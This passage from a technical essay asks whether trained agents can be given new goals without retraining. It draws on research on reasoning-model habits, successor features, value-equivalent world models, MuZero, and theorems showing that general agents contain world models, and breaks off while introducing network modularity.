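Since 2024, developers of language models have shifted some computation back to run time. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, often trying several approaches and checking its work. The user states the objective in the prompt. This looks like run-time search toward a goal the user can set freely, which would count against the claim that efficient agents can't be redirected.

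AlphaZero gets the result of a finished game from the rules, which are outside its network. But when a reasoning model checks its own answer in words, the check comes from the same network as the answer, and the way it checks is also learned. Its search could therefore consist of stored habits of reasoning, which might work badly on problems they don't fit.

Training seems to build on such habits. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports research that attributes much of the improvement to four of them: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Language models that already showed these patterns gained from reinforcement learning, while models without them struggled to gain from the same training. *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found habits that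 persisted across tasks. Checking results and setting subgoals are useful for almost any objective, so an agent that stores these habits can still use them when its goal changes, and these findings don't count against retargeting.

The more worrying evidence is that models sometimes apply habits in the wrong situations. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models that had learned to reason by imitating the output of other models. Their choice of strategy correlated more with irrelevant wording than with the structure of the problem, and starting the answer with "Let" or "To" could change how long they reasoned and whether they were right. They also backtracked too little on arithmetic with altered rules, but did so on factual questions, where it hurt their performance.

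A model can also apply a stored solution to a familiar problem whose conditions have changed. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on the puzzle about breeding rabbits, whose answer is the Fibonacci sequence, but makes the rabbits permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model treated the condition as too trivial to be meant literally, assumed the infertility was temporary, and used the Fibonacci sequence anyway. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 language models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, often because they reproduced the stock solution. Prompting them to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

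Longer reasoning may not correct these errors. According to the survey, reflection while answering mostly confirms the answer the model already has and rarely changes it. Reflection helps mainly when it is included in the training data, because it makes the model's first attempt more accurate. This resembles AlphaZero's loop, in that the network learns from the results of deliberation.

*TuringSpace* (2026) found something similar in interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. The researchers read the full reasoning of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and had Claude Opus 5.5 label the errors. Wrong beliefs typically formed in the first few steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on them. The models often justified a wrong belief by assuming how such puzzles usually work, with no support from anything on the screen. The figures depend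 on another AI model's judgement, but the pattern fits the earlier studies.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, failed at about the same point as they did without it. Because the researchers had supplied the strategy, the failure came from trouble carrying out a long procedure exactly, rather than from a bad habit of choosing strategies. A system with that trouble cannot rely on written reasoning alone to run a long search.

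A user can give a reasoning model a new objective in a sentence, without further training, and the model will often pursue it well. This is strong evidence against the idea that an efficient agent has to be built around a single goal. How well the model pursues an unusual objective probably still depends on whether its reasoning habits suit that objective. A model that can run a program against the user's tests should depend less on those habits, because the tests provide a check outside the network.

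Most of the 2025 studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The studies also mostly changed the facts of a puzzle while keeping the aim of solving it, which is slightly different from retargeting. A more direct test would change only the objective, for example by asking for the longest solution to the Tower of Hanoi that never repeats a position.

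## Which stored knowledge depends on the goal

The argument's next premise, P2, is that what an agent stores depends on the goal it was planning for. This is more true of some kinds of stored knowledge than others. An agent may store facts about what its actions do, features (properties of a situation that it has learned to detect), estimates of value, and habits of action.

### The corridor after the reward moves

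The delivery robot's goal was the laboratory in room 5. Using a discount factor of 0.9, it learned values of 1 for room 4, 0.9 for room 3, 0.81 for room 2 and 0.729 for room 1. If an engineer moves the reward to the pharmacy in room 1, the correct values become 1 for room 2, 0.9 for room 3, 0.81 for room 4 and 0.729 for room 5.

| What the robot stores | Example | After the reward moves to room 1 |
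|---|---|---|
| Transition knowledge | Moving right from room 3 leads to room 4 | Still true |
| Features | This is room 3 | Still true, if the robot ever learned to tell the rooms apart |
| Value estimates | Room 4 is worth 1, room 2 is worth 0.81 | Wrong everywhere except room 3 |
| Action habits | Go right | Wrong in every room |

A robot that keeps using the old values does worse than one that has learned nothing. In room 3, it compares the values of room 2 (0.81) and room 4 (1), goes right, and never reaches the pharmacy. A robot that moved at random from room 3, turning back at the laboratory end, would get there in 12 moves on average. The distance estimates that guide A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can mislead in the same way, because each is for a particular destination.

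A robot that kept its map of the corridor can still plan a route to the pharmacy. (Some designers train value-equivalent models, which only have to be accurate about what affects the reward, and these are less neutral between goals.)

Whether the features survive depends on what the robot needed them for. A robot that steers by camera has to tell the rooms apart to estimate their values, since each room has a different value. But "go right" is the same in every room, so a robot that learned only this policy might never have learned to distinguish room 2 from room 4.

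The damage also depends on the new goal. If the engineer had doubled the laboratory's reward, every value would double and the policy would stay correct. If the reward had moved to room 4, "go right" would still be the best move in rooms 1 to 3.

### Successor features

One can try to store predictions about the future in a form that doesn't include the reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for a move is a weighted sum of features of that move:

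r = φ · w

φ is a list of features, and w is a list of weights for how much the agent wants each feature. In the corridor, the features could be "enters the laboratory" and "enters the pharmacy". The original goal is then w = (1, 0), and the new one is w = (0, 1).

Let Q_π(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the weights can come outside the expectation:

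Q_π(s, a) = ψ_π(s, a) · w

The *successor features* ψ_π(s, a) are the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects. The weights w set how much each feature is worth, so when the goal changes, the agent only has to replace w and multiply it by ψ_π again. Barreto and colleagues compare this to an animal that wants water more when thirsty and food more when hungry.

However, ψ_π describes what will happen *if the agent follows π*. The robot learned its successor features while following the policy "go right". The table shows what it predicts will happen after each first move, and what it would predict if it had stored the policy "go left" instead.

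| Room and first move | Laboratory, then always right | Pharmacy, then always right | Pharmacy, then always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 2, left | 0.656 | 1 | 1 |
| Room 2, right | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Room 3, left | 0.729 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Room 3, right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Room 4, left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Room 4, right | 1 | 0 | 0.656 |

With w = (0, 1) and only the rightward policy stored, the robot uses the column "Pharmacy, then always right". In room 2 it correctly goes left, because a single move takes it into the pharmacy. In rooms 3 and 4 both moves score zero. Moving left from room 3 brings the robot closer to the pharmacy, but the stored prediction assumes that it will then turn round and head for the laboratory. The robot could compute new successor features for its slightly improved policy and repeat the process, extending the correct behaviour by one room each time, but this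 would require further planning or learning, which the stored features were supposed to avoid.

If the robot has also stored the leftward policy, it can go straight to the pharmacy. Barreto and colleagues call the general method *generalised policy improvement*. The agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q_{π_i}(s, a)

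They prove that, if the estimates are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy. It can also do better than all of them. Suppose both rooms give a reward of 1 and the run ends when the robot enters either one. The combined policy goes left from room 2 and right from room 4, though neither stored policy does both.

A further result limits how much the agent can lose compared with the best policy for the new goal:

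loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest possible size of the feature list, ε is the largest error in the estimates, and min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has a stored policy. An agent should therefore do well on a goal that is very similar to one it has practised.

But the bound is very loose. In the corridor, 2/(1 − γ) is 20, φ_max is 1, and the distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is about 1.41. With exact estimates, the bound on the loss of a robot that has only practised for the laboratory is about 28, but the best possible return is only 1. The bound is only informative if the new weights are within 0.05 of the old ones. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to how much behaviour has to change. Doubling the laboratory's reward moves the weights by 1, which gives a bound of 20, though the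 old policy is still optimal.

Barreto and colleagues got better results than the bound would suggest. In one experiment, a simulated agent moved through four rooms, collecting or avoiding three kinds of object whose rewards changed every 20,000 moves, for 250 tasks. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, and that method got about double the return of ordinary Q-learning. In a second experiment, a two-jointed robot arm had to reach 12 targets but could practise on only four. As it practised on one target, it also got better at the others, including the eight it never trained on. But the researchers had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it could already represent the goals it hadn't trained on.

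Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that had to cross a 10 × 10 grid using one set of successor features, without a library of policies. When they moved the start and the goal by one cell, the agent adapted much faster with its old features than when it started again. When they moved the goal to a different corner, the result depended on how much the agent explored. If it took random actions 30% of the time throughout, it learned to reach the first corner but then ran out of time on the others. It did well again when a goal like the first came back.

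Lehnert and colleagues avoided this failure by making the agent act almost at random after each change and then gradually reducing the randomness. The agent then took an average of about 35 moves per run, compared with 99 for a version of Q-learning given the same burst of exploration. So the stored features were useful even for a distant goal, but only after the agent had stopped acting on its old policy. They conclude that successor features do not carry over from one optimal policy to another and can only serve as a starting point in the search for a new one.

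### Storing answers for many goals

A goal-conditioned policy avoids this problem by training for many goals from the start. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, propose describing a goal by its distance in time from every state. In the corridor, these descriptions are just lists of the number of moves from rooms 1 to 5:

- pharmacy (room 1): 0, 1, 2, 3, 4
- room 3: 2, 1, 0, 1, 2
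- laboratory (room 5): 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

With one of these lists, the robot only has to move to the neighbouring room with the smaller number. Park and colleagues prove that such a description always contains enough information for the best policy for reaching the goal. They also report that learned approximations of it improved performance on 20 simulated tasks.

Each list is equivalent to a value function, because a room d moves from the goal is worth 0.9^(d−1). The laboratory's list is useless for reaching the pharmacy, but the lists for all five rooms together depend only on the corridor's layout, and one could reconstruct the map from them. Value estimates stored for one goal therefore depend on that goal, while a complete set covering every goal contains the same knowledge as a map. The complete set requires more storage and training. Five rooms need 25 numbers instead of five, and a building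 with 1,000 rooms would need a million instead of 1,000, unless a network can compress them.

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out that an agent trained only to reach single targets can't handle requests to reach the nearer of two targets, or to reach one while avoiding certain places. They wanted an agent that could explore without any reward and then act well for whatever reward function a user gave it later.

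Their method, the *forward-backward representation*, trains two networks, F and B, which both output lists of d numbers. Every possible goal corresponds to another list of d numbers, z, and the agent has a policy π_z for each z. The method works as follows:

1. The agent explores and records which states its actions lead to.
2. It trains F and B so that F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) predicts how much discounted time it will spend taking action a′ in state s′, if it starts with action a in state s and then follows π_z. (The prediction is relative to how common that state and action are in the training data.)
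3. When a user supplies a reward function r, the agent computes z by averaging r(s, a) · B(s, a) over its training data.
4. In each state, it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

F makes predictions like those of successor features, but they also depend on z. The robot would predict that it will go left when z stands for the pharmacy and right when z stands for the laboratory. If the training in step 2 is perfect, F(s, a, z) · z is the expected return of π_z for the user's reward. Since π_z always takes the action with the highest predicted return, it is then an optimal policy. The agent doesn't have to plan or learn anything more when it receives the goal.

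This amortizes over a family of goals instead of a single one. During training, the agent samples z at random, so it trains for goals no one has asked for yet.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. With a large enough d, their agent reached its targets about as often as agents trained specifically to reach targets, and needed no more experience. It could also reach the nearer of two targets or avoid forbidden places, though Touati and Ollivier give only examples of successful runs for these tasks. The environments were fairly small, and Touati and Ollivier warn that preparing for every reward may not give the best performance on any particular one.

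### The limits of the family

The list z has only d numbers, so it can't represent every reward function exactly. In one maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped next to its goal because the representation did not clearly distinguish neighbouring positions. Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. For Ms. Pac-Man, they trained B on the player's position alone, so the agent's goals could depend only on position. A delivery robot trained the same way could go to any room, but if a nurse asked it to keep the parcels upright, z would be zero and the robot would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

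*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that for an exact representation, d must be at least the number of states times the number of actions. That product is 10 in the corridor, but it is infinite for a robot whose position can vary continuously. If d is smaller, the errors in the predicted values are arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

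They also found that training is difficult because F and the policies depend on each other, so each has to be learned while the other is changing. Even in an environment with three states and three actions, the networks had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps. Zheng and colleagues suggest learning to predict the future under a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improving that policy by one step for each new reward.

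Whether this arrangement fails, as the similar one did in the corridor, depends on which policy the agent stores. Suppose the robot collected its data by wandering at random and turning back at the laboratory end. The discounted expectation of reaching the pharmacy, counting only the first visit, would be 0.72 from room 2, 0.49 from room 3 and 0.37 from room 4. Although wandering is slow, these numbers rise towards the pharmacy, so the best policy is to move to the neighbouring room with the higher number. Knowledge of what happens under a random policy is more reusable than knowledge of what happens under an excellent policy for the wrong goal. In a large building, though, random wandering would hardly ever reach a distant room, so the robot would learn little about how to get there.

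On 10 sets of simulated control tasks, the simpler method did better than the original on average, but not on all of them. For example, it raised a four-legged robot's score from 246 to 645 but lowered a walking robot's from 400 to 379. Zheng and colleagues compared only methods that adapt without further training, so their results don't show how much worse such an agent performs than one trained for each task. They also acknowledge that one step of improvement may not find the best policy.

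Other methods cover different families of goals. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, train a network on many policies and several reward functions. A user can then ask for a policy that meets new requirements, such as a minimum return on one of those reward functions, without retraining. The requirements can refer only to the reward functions used in training.

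### Habits in language-model agents

Language models know a good deal about what actions do before anyone trains them as agents, so they are a useful test of whether such knowledge is enough. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual training encourages an agent to ignore this knowledge, because each situation comes with only one goal. An agent that always reaches a shop's checkout page while trying to buy something can learn to place the order there without considering what placing an order does. This habit is correct on every training example but wrong if the user wants to change what is in the basket.

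They address this by keeping the situation fixed and changing the goal. Another language model proposes alternative goals for a situation the agent has reached. The researchers execute a set of possible actions from that point, and the second model labels which ones advance each goal. The agent then learns to rank the good actions above the bad ones, especially the bad ones it was inclined to take. At the checkout, "place the order" ranks higher when the goal is to buy now, and "return to the basket" ranks higher when the goal is to revise the selection, so no fixed habit for the checkout page can get both rankings right.

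Guo and colleagues examined the effects in a text-based game of household tasks, such as putting a clean bowl in a cabinet. They started with a small language model that had learned from successful demonstrations, then trained it further in different ways. They measured its success on 134 unfamiliar games. They also built 812 pairs of goals that shared a situation but had different correct actions, and counted how often the model got both right. A "habitual error" means choosing the action that was correct for the other goal in the pair.

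| Further training | Success on unfamiliar games | Both goals of a pair right | Habitual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Ranking actions, original goals | 85.9% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Imitating good actions, with alternative goals | 84.3% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| Ranking actions, with alternative goals (EVOKE) | 91.8% | 46.8% | 6.4% |

Ranking actions under the original goals greatly improved the model's success in the games but hardly helped it respond to a change of goal. Success in training on one goal per situation is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be redirected. Adding alternative goals nearly doubled the share of pairs the model got right. It didn't improve success by itself, since imitation with alternative goals did slightly worse in the games than ranking without them. The model had the highest success rate when training combined ranking with alternative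 goals.

Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that controlled for the number of training examples, since having more examples could explain some of the benefit. They gave two versions of the model the same number of examples, but replaced the original goal with an alternative in half of one version's examples. That version succeeded in 84.5% of unfamiliar games, compared with 78.8% for the other.

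They also tested whether the model knew what its actions would do by training a simple classifier to predict an action's result, such as whether an object would end up hot or clean, from the model's internal activity before the action. The classifier was right at least 97% of the time, even in difficult cases where the same command had different results at different points in a game. It was this accurate both before the model had any training on the game and after the demonstrations. Habits still determined much of what the model did. A classifier can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it, and the errors on the goal pairs suggest that the model often didn't.

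Even after EVOKE's training, the model got both goals right in fewer than half of the pairs. The unfamiliar games involved the same six kinds of household task as the training games, so the 91.8% result doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind of goal.

P2 is therefore truer of some agents than others, depending partly on their training. An agent's values and habits fit the range of goals it practised for, which may be one destination, every room in a building, or six kinds of housework. Within that range, replacing the goal can be as simple as supplying a new input, and C1, the claim that a new goal makes the agent less competent until it learns more, is false or nearly so. Outside it, the agent must rely on what it knows about the world apart from its goals. A wide range helps a developer who discovers after training that the objective was wrong only if it includes the right objective.

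## World models that keep only what the task needs

When an agent's stored values and habits don't fit a new goal, it can still plan for that goal if its world model covers whatever the goal involves. P3, the third premise of the argument from stored solutions, is that the model often won't cover this, because it too keeps only what the old goal needed. There are good reasons to build agents this way. A delivery robot that tracked the colour of every wall would have less memory for predicting where its moves lead. But a later goal may depend on a detail the robot dropped.

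### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state exactly how wrong a world model can be without affecting planning. They use the *Bellman operator*, which takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and updates it by looking one move ahead:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ·v(S′) ]

Here A is the action that policy π takes in state s, and S′ is the next state. If the robot's policy is "go right", γ is 0.9 and v(room 4) is 1, the update for room 3 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Repeating the update from any starting guess eventually gives the policy's true values, so a planner that works this way needs only correct updates from its world model.

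A world model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

T̃_π is the update computed with the model, and T_π is the one computed with the true rewards and transitions. The model can be wrong about anything that doesn't change these updates.

Enlarging either set can only shrink the class of acceptable models. Suppose the robot knows the rewards and has to learn just the transition probabilities. The corridor has 10 combinations of room and action, and for each one the probabilities of the five possible next rooms must add up to 1, which leaves four free. The robot therefore starts with 40 free dimensions. Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most

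|S| · (|S|·|A| − m·k)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With the policies "always left" and "always right" and three functions, the bound is 5 × (10 − 6) = 20. With five functions it is zero, so only the true model is left. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of ones already in the set rules out nothing further.

Grimm and colleagues recommend stopping well short of that point when an agent has limited capacity. They collected data from random actions in small tasks, such as moving through four rooms or balancing a pole on a cart. They limited how complex the models could be, and fitted some to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to be value equivalent. Planning with the value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially under the tightest limits. This supports P3 as a description of efficient design, at least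 for an agent that will only ever have one reward function.

### Two doors

Suppose the robot is in a hall. Turning left takes it to a red door and turning right takes it to a blue one. Both doors open automatically, so any move the robot makes at either door earns a reward of 1. Every policy therefore has a value of 1 at each door and 0.9 in the hall.

If every function in V gives the two doors the same number, at least two inaccurate models are value equivalent here for any set of policies. The *merged* model has a single state for both doors, "at a door". The *scrambled* model has a separate state for each door, but predicts that either turn leads to either door with probability 1/2.

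Now the hospital decides that parcels must go through the red door, so the reward is 1 there and 0 at the blue door. An engineer can't write this reward function in terms of the merged model's states, because that model has only one door. The engineer can write it for the scrambled model, but that model gives both turns an expected return of 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, so the planner ranks them equally. The correct figures are 0.9 for turning left and 0 for turning right. More planning would not help in either case, and the robot has to go back and look at the doors.

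Adding a single function to V that gave the doors different numbers would have ruled out both models. So a designer can make the robot keep track of colour, but only if they anticipate that it will matter.

The later definition in *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give the correct value function for each policy in a set. Even if the set contains every possible policy, the model can be completely wrong about how an irrelevant feature behaves, such as the background of an image, and planning with it still yields the best policy. In one demonstration, the model predicted diagonal moves through a set of rooms where the real environment allowed none, but the errors cancelled so that every policy had the right value. These values are all for one reward function, so the errors might no longer cancel if an engineer moved the reward to another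 room.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue similarly that a person's or animal's goal determines how it divides up its experience. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all the routes there as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to separate the routes that pass a café from those that don't. This is compatible with easy retargeting, so it doesn't establish P3. A person who starts to want coffee on the way can regroup the routes at once if they remember where the café is. Amir and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the agent has a fixed model of its environment underneath these groupings. P3 needs the stronger claim that the agent never stored the café's location, or has lost it.

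### How MuZero learns its model

The best-known agent with a task-shaped model is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It uses a tree search like AlphaZero's, but has to learn a substitute for the rules of the game. It works as follows:

1. A representation network turns recent observations, such as images of the screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
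2. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
3. A prediction network takes any hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value.
4. The search uses these networks to compare sequences of actions, and the agent chooses its move from the result.
5. In training, the dynamics network runs forward for five steps along the actions that the agent really took. The training algorithm then adjusts all three networks together to reduce their errors.

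The loss adds up three errors for each step k from 0 to K, where K = 5:

loss = Σ_k [ l_r(u, r) + l_v(z, v) + l_p(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted reward r with the reward u that the agent received. The second compares the predicted value v with a target z, which is the sum of the rewards that followed and an estimate from a later search. In board games, the target is the final result. The last two terms work as they do in AlphaZero's loss.

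MuZero's training loss has no term that compares a predicted screen with the real one. Schrittwieser and colleagues see this as an advantage because it greatly reduces how much information the model has to maintain. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without being given the rules. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent, which had no world model.

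MuZero's dynamics network predicts the reward, so an engineer who wanted to give MuZero a new objective would have no separate reward function to rewrite. One could train a new network to predict the new reward from the hidden states, but this would work only if the hidden states still contained the relevant information. They might, because the loss allows MuZero to discard a detail such as the colour of a door but doesn't penalise it for keeping it, and a large network could retain a lot that it doesn't need. Experiments are needed to find out what a trained model lacks, since the theory shows only what it may lack.

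### Unfamiliar policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then followed various sequences of actions from states the agents reached in normal play, and compared the total reward the learned model predicted with the true total.

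The predictions were very accurate over a few steps but got worse over longer horizons, even for the agent's own policy. He and colleagues next tested every eight-action sequence in the pole task and every four-action sequence in the others. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. Models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the same agent's later, better policies in the pole and landing tasks. This was less evident in Breakout, where the predictions covered only five steps.

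They also tested whether the model was good enough to plan with on its own. They removed the stored value estimates and made the search treat all moves equally instead of favouring the stored policy's choices. With the learned model, this unguided search worked somewhat in the pole task, though much worse than with a perfect model, and failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning beat the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the policy helps partly by keeping the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

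This makes MuZero harder to retarget than the fully factored robot. A new goal usually requires actions that the old policy avoided, and the model is least reliable for those actions. An engineer couldn't solve this by removing the old policy from the search, since the search performed badly without it. But He and colleagues never changed the reward, so they didn't measure how MuZero would do at a new goal. Their tasks were also small. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's guided search with a learned model did as well as AlphaZero's search with the true rules, even when MuZero's search ran for about 100 times as long as in training.

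### Predicting observations and exploring without reward

MuZero's errors on unfamiliar actions have two possible causes. It might have learned too little about each situation because it was trained to predict only rewards, values and policies. Or it might have had too little experience of those actions, in which case a model trained to predict every pixel would probably also do badly. P3 concerns both causes, since a goal affects what an agent records and where it goes.

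The Dreamer agents address the first problem. They learn a model that predicts observations, then train a policy entirely on experience the model generates. If a robot's model has to reproduce the camera image, it has to keep the colour of the door. That requirement would have excluded the merged model, and probably the scrambled one too. Plan2Explore addresses the second problem by having an agent explore before it has a task, going where its model is uncertain. The agent then uses the model to learn a policy for whatever reward function it is given. A robot that explored this way would have a reason to visit both doors, even if its first task made them equivalent.

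The main drawback of predicting observations is the model capacity it takes up. Schrittwieser et al. objected in 2019 that planning in pixels was computationally intractable for large problems. Models that plan with a compressed description but must still reconstruct the image from it spend most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. He et al. make a similar complaint about wasted training. They also suggest, but didn't test, that predicting observations might help a network generalise when data is scarce, because it gives the network more to learn from in each situation.

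In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested whether richer training targets help MuZero in new situations. They added training objectives such as reconstructing images and distinguishing the frames that came next from unrelated ones. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, both planning and the extra objectives improved the agent's scores on levels it had never seen. These levels had new layouts but largely the same scoring rules, so the agent did not have to handle a new goal.

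To test new goals, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. The agent trained on 45 tasks and then had to adapt to others with different reward functions. Planning and the extra objectives helped less here, and they conclude that transfer to new tasks may need a different approach. This is a problem for the idea that a fuller world model is enough to make an agent's goal replaceable. Pushing a new object in a new way requires a good policy as well as knowledge of what the arm can do, and 45 tasks may be too few to learn a policy that adapts easily. But the result is old, covers one kind of agent, and doesn't show how well a much larger model would transfer.

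Researchers still work with both kinds of model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers models that predict observations directly and models that predict in a latent space, meaning a compressed internal description, and treats language models as implicit world models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls value equivalence a useful principle, but notes that a model can be good enough for a restricted set of policies and value functions and still be too inaccurate to simulate the environment. An engineer with a new reward function would usually need a model that can simulate the environment.

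### Why general agents need a world model

The strongest argument against applying P3 to every agent is a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, the agent observes them fully, and the transition probabilities never change
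- every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions
- the agent is a goal-conditioned policy that always chooses the same action for the same history and goal
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance

A goal here can be a sequence, such as "go to room 3, then move right and end up in room 4", or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Someone who can ask the agent to pursue different goals, and watch what it does, can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

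|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that moving right from room 3 succeeds with probability 0.8. If δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.19 for n = 11 and 0.06 for n = 101. Even if δ = 0.5, the bound for n = 101 is 0.08, so an agent that fails often must still encode accurate information about this move if its goals are long enough.

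The proof gives the agent a series of bets. The robot must try to move right from room 3 a total of 10 times, going back there after each attempt. It achieves its goal in either of two ways:

- its first move is left, and then at most r of the 10 attempts succeed
- its first move is right, and then more than r of them succeed

The robot can't affect how often its wheels slip, so its best option is to choose the more likely outcome. If the chance of success is 0.8, the probability of at most 7 successes is 0.32 and the probability of at most 8 is 0.62. A perfect agent will therefore start by moving right when r is 7 and left when r is 8. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the chance of success is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts would narrow this range. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but switching far from the right place would make it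 fail more often than δ allows.

An agent that can do this for every action and room must have information about all the transition probabilities somewhere in its policy. An agent with the merged model of the two doors couldn't do this, because it couldn't go to the red door on request.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the last assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its model. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

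*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by extending the result to agents that choose actions at random and environments that the agent can only partly observe. The guarantee for randomising agents is weaker and requires δ to be below 1/2. For P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and goals with up to 201 steps, the bound on the error rises from about 0.04 to 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

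### Agents the theorem doesn't cover

The bets work because the observer can change the goal and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent has a single goal, the observer sees only one policy and may learn almost nothing from it. For example, going right is the robot's best way to the laboratory whether its wheels slip 1% or 40% of the time, so it can follow that policy perfectly without knowing how often they slip. The theorem doesn't cover MuZero trained on one game either, because it too has a single goal.

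Agents that only pursue immediate goals are also an exception. With n = 1, the denominator in the bound is zero, so the bound gives no information. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method could do better. If a goal depends only on what happens right after the first action, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it, but not how likely. Many different sets of transition probabilities lead to the same choices. Longer goals can force the agent to compare the probabilities of two sequences of events, and a ranking of single actions isn't enough for that.

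P3 is therefore plausible for a specialist that learned from one reward function and false for a sufficiently general agent. But a general agent can still be hard to retarget, because the theorem covers only the states that the agent's goals can refer to. A robot that can reach any room in any order must know the building's layout, but if it never had a goal involving colour, it might still be unable to tell a red door from a blue one.

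As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An engineer could in principle extract the world model by asking the agent to pursue many different goals, then give it to a separate planner with a new reward function. This would replace the goal without retraining, but would lose whatever speed the agent gained from its stored solutions. Without such a planner, the agent might act out of habit even when the information in its policy favors a different action, as the language model in the household games often did.

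## When networks develop separate modules

P4, the last premise of the argument from stored solutions, is that training does not by itself place the goal in a replaceable part. The factored delivery robot has such a part because an engineer put it there. Nobody designs the inside of an evolved or trained network this way, so it has separable parts only if selection or training happened to favour them.

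Evolution sometimes favours separate modules. *Evolution of Modularity*, an online post, mentions that biologists can swap the receptor circuits of bacteria to make them follow different chemical gradients. The altered bacteria have a new target and can still swim. But the post also notes that simulated evolution usually produces designs that are "a mess", with no clear parts. Comparing the two cases should help show when P4 holds.

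### Structure and function

*Structural modularity* concerns a network's wiring. A network is structurally modular if it divides into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. Counting the connections between groups is not enough to measure this, as Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, because putting every node into one group brings the count to zero without revealing anything about the network. The standard measure, Q, instead compares the connections inside groups with the number one would expect by chance:

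Q = (1/2m) · Σ_ij (A_ij − k_i·k_j/2m) · δ(g_i, g_j)

Here m is the number of connections, and A_ij is 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 if they aren't. Node i has k_i connections, so k_i·k_j/2m is the expected number between i and j if connections were random. The last factor is 1 if both nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

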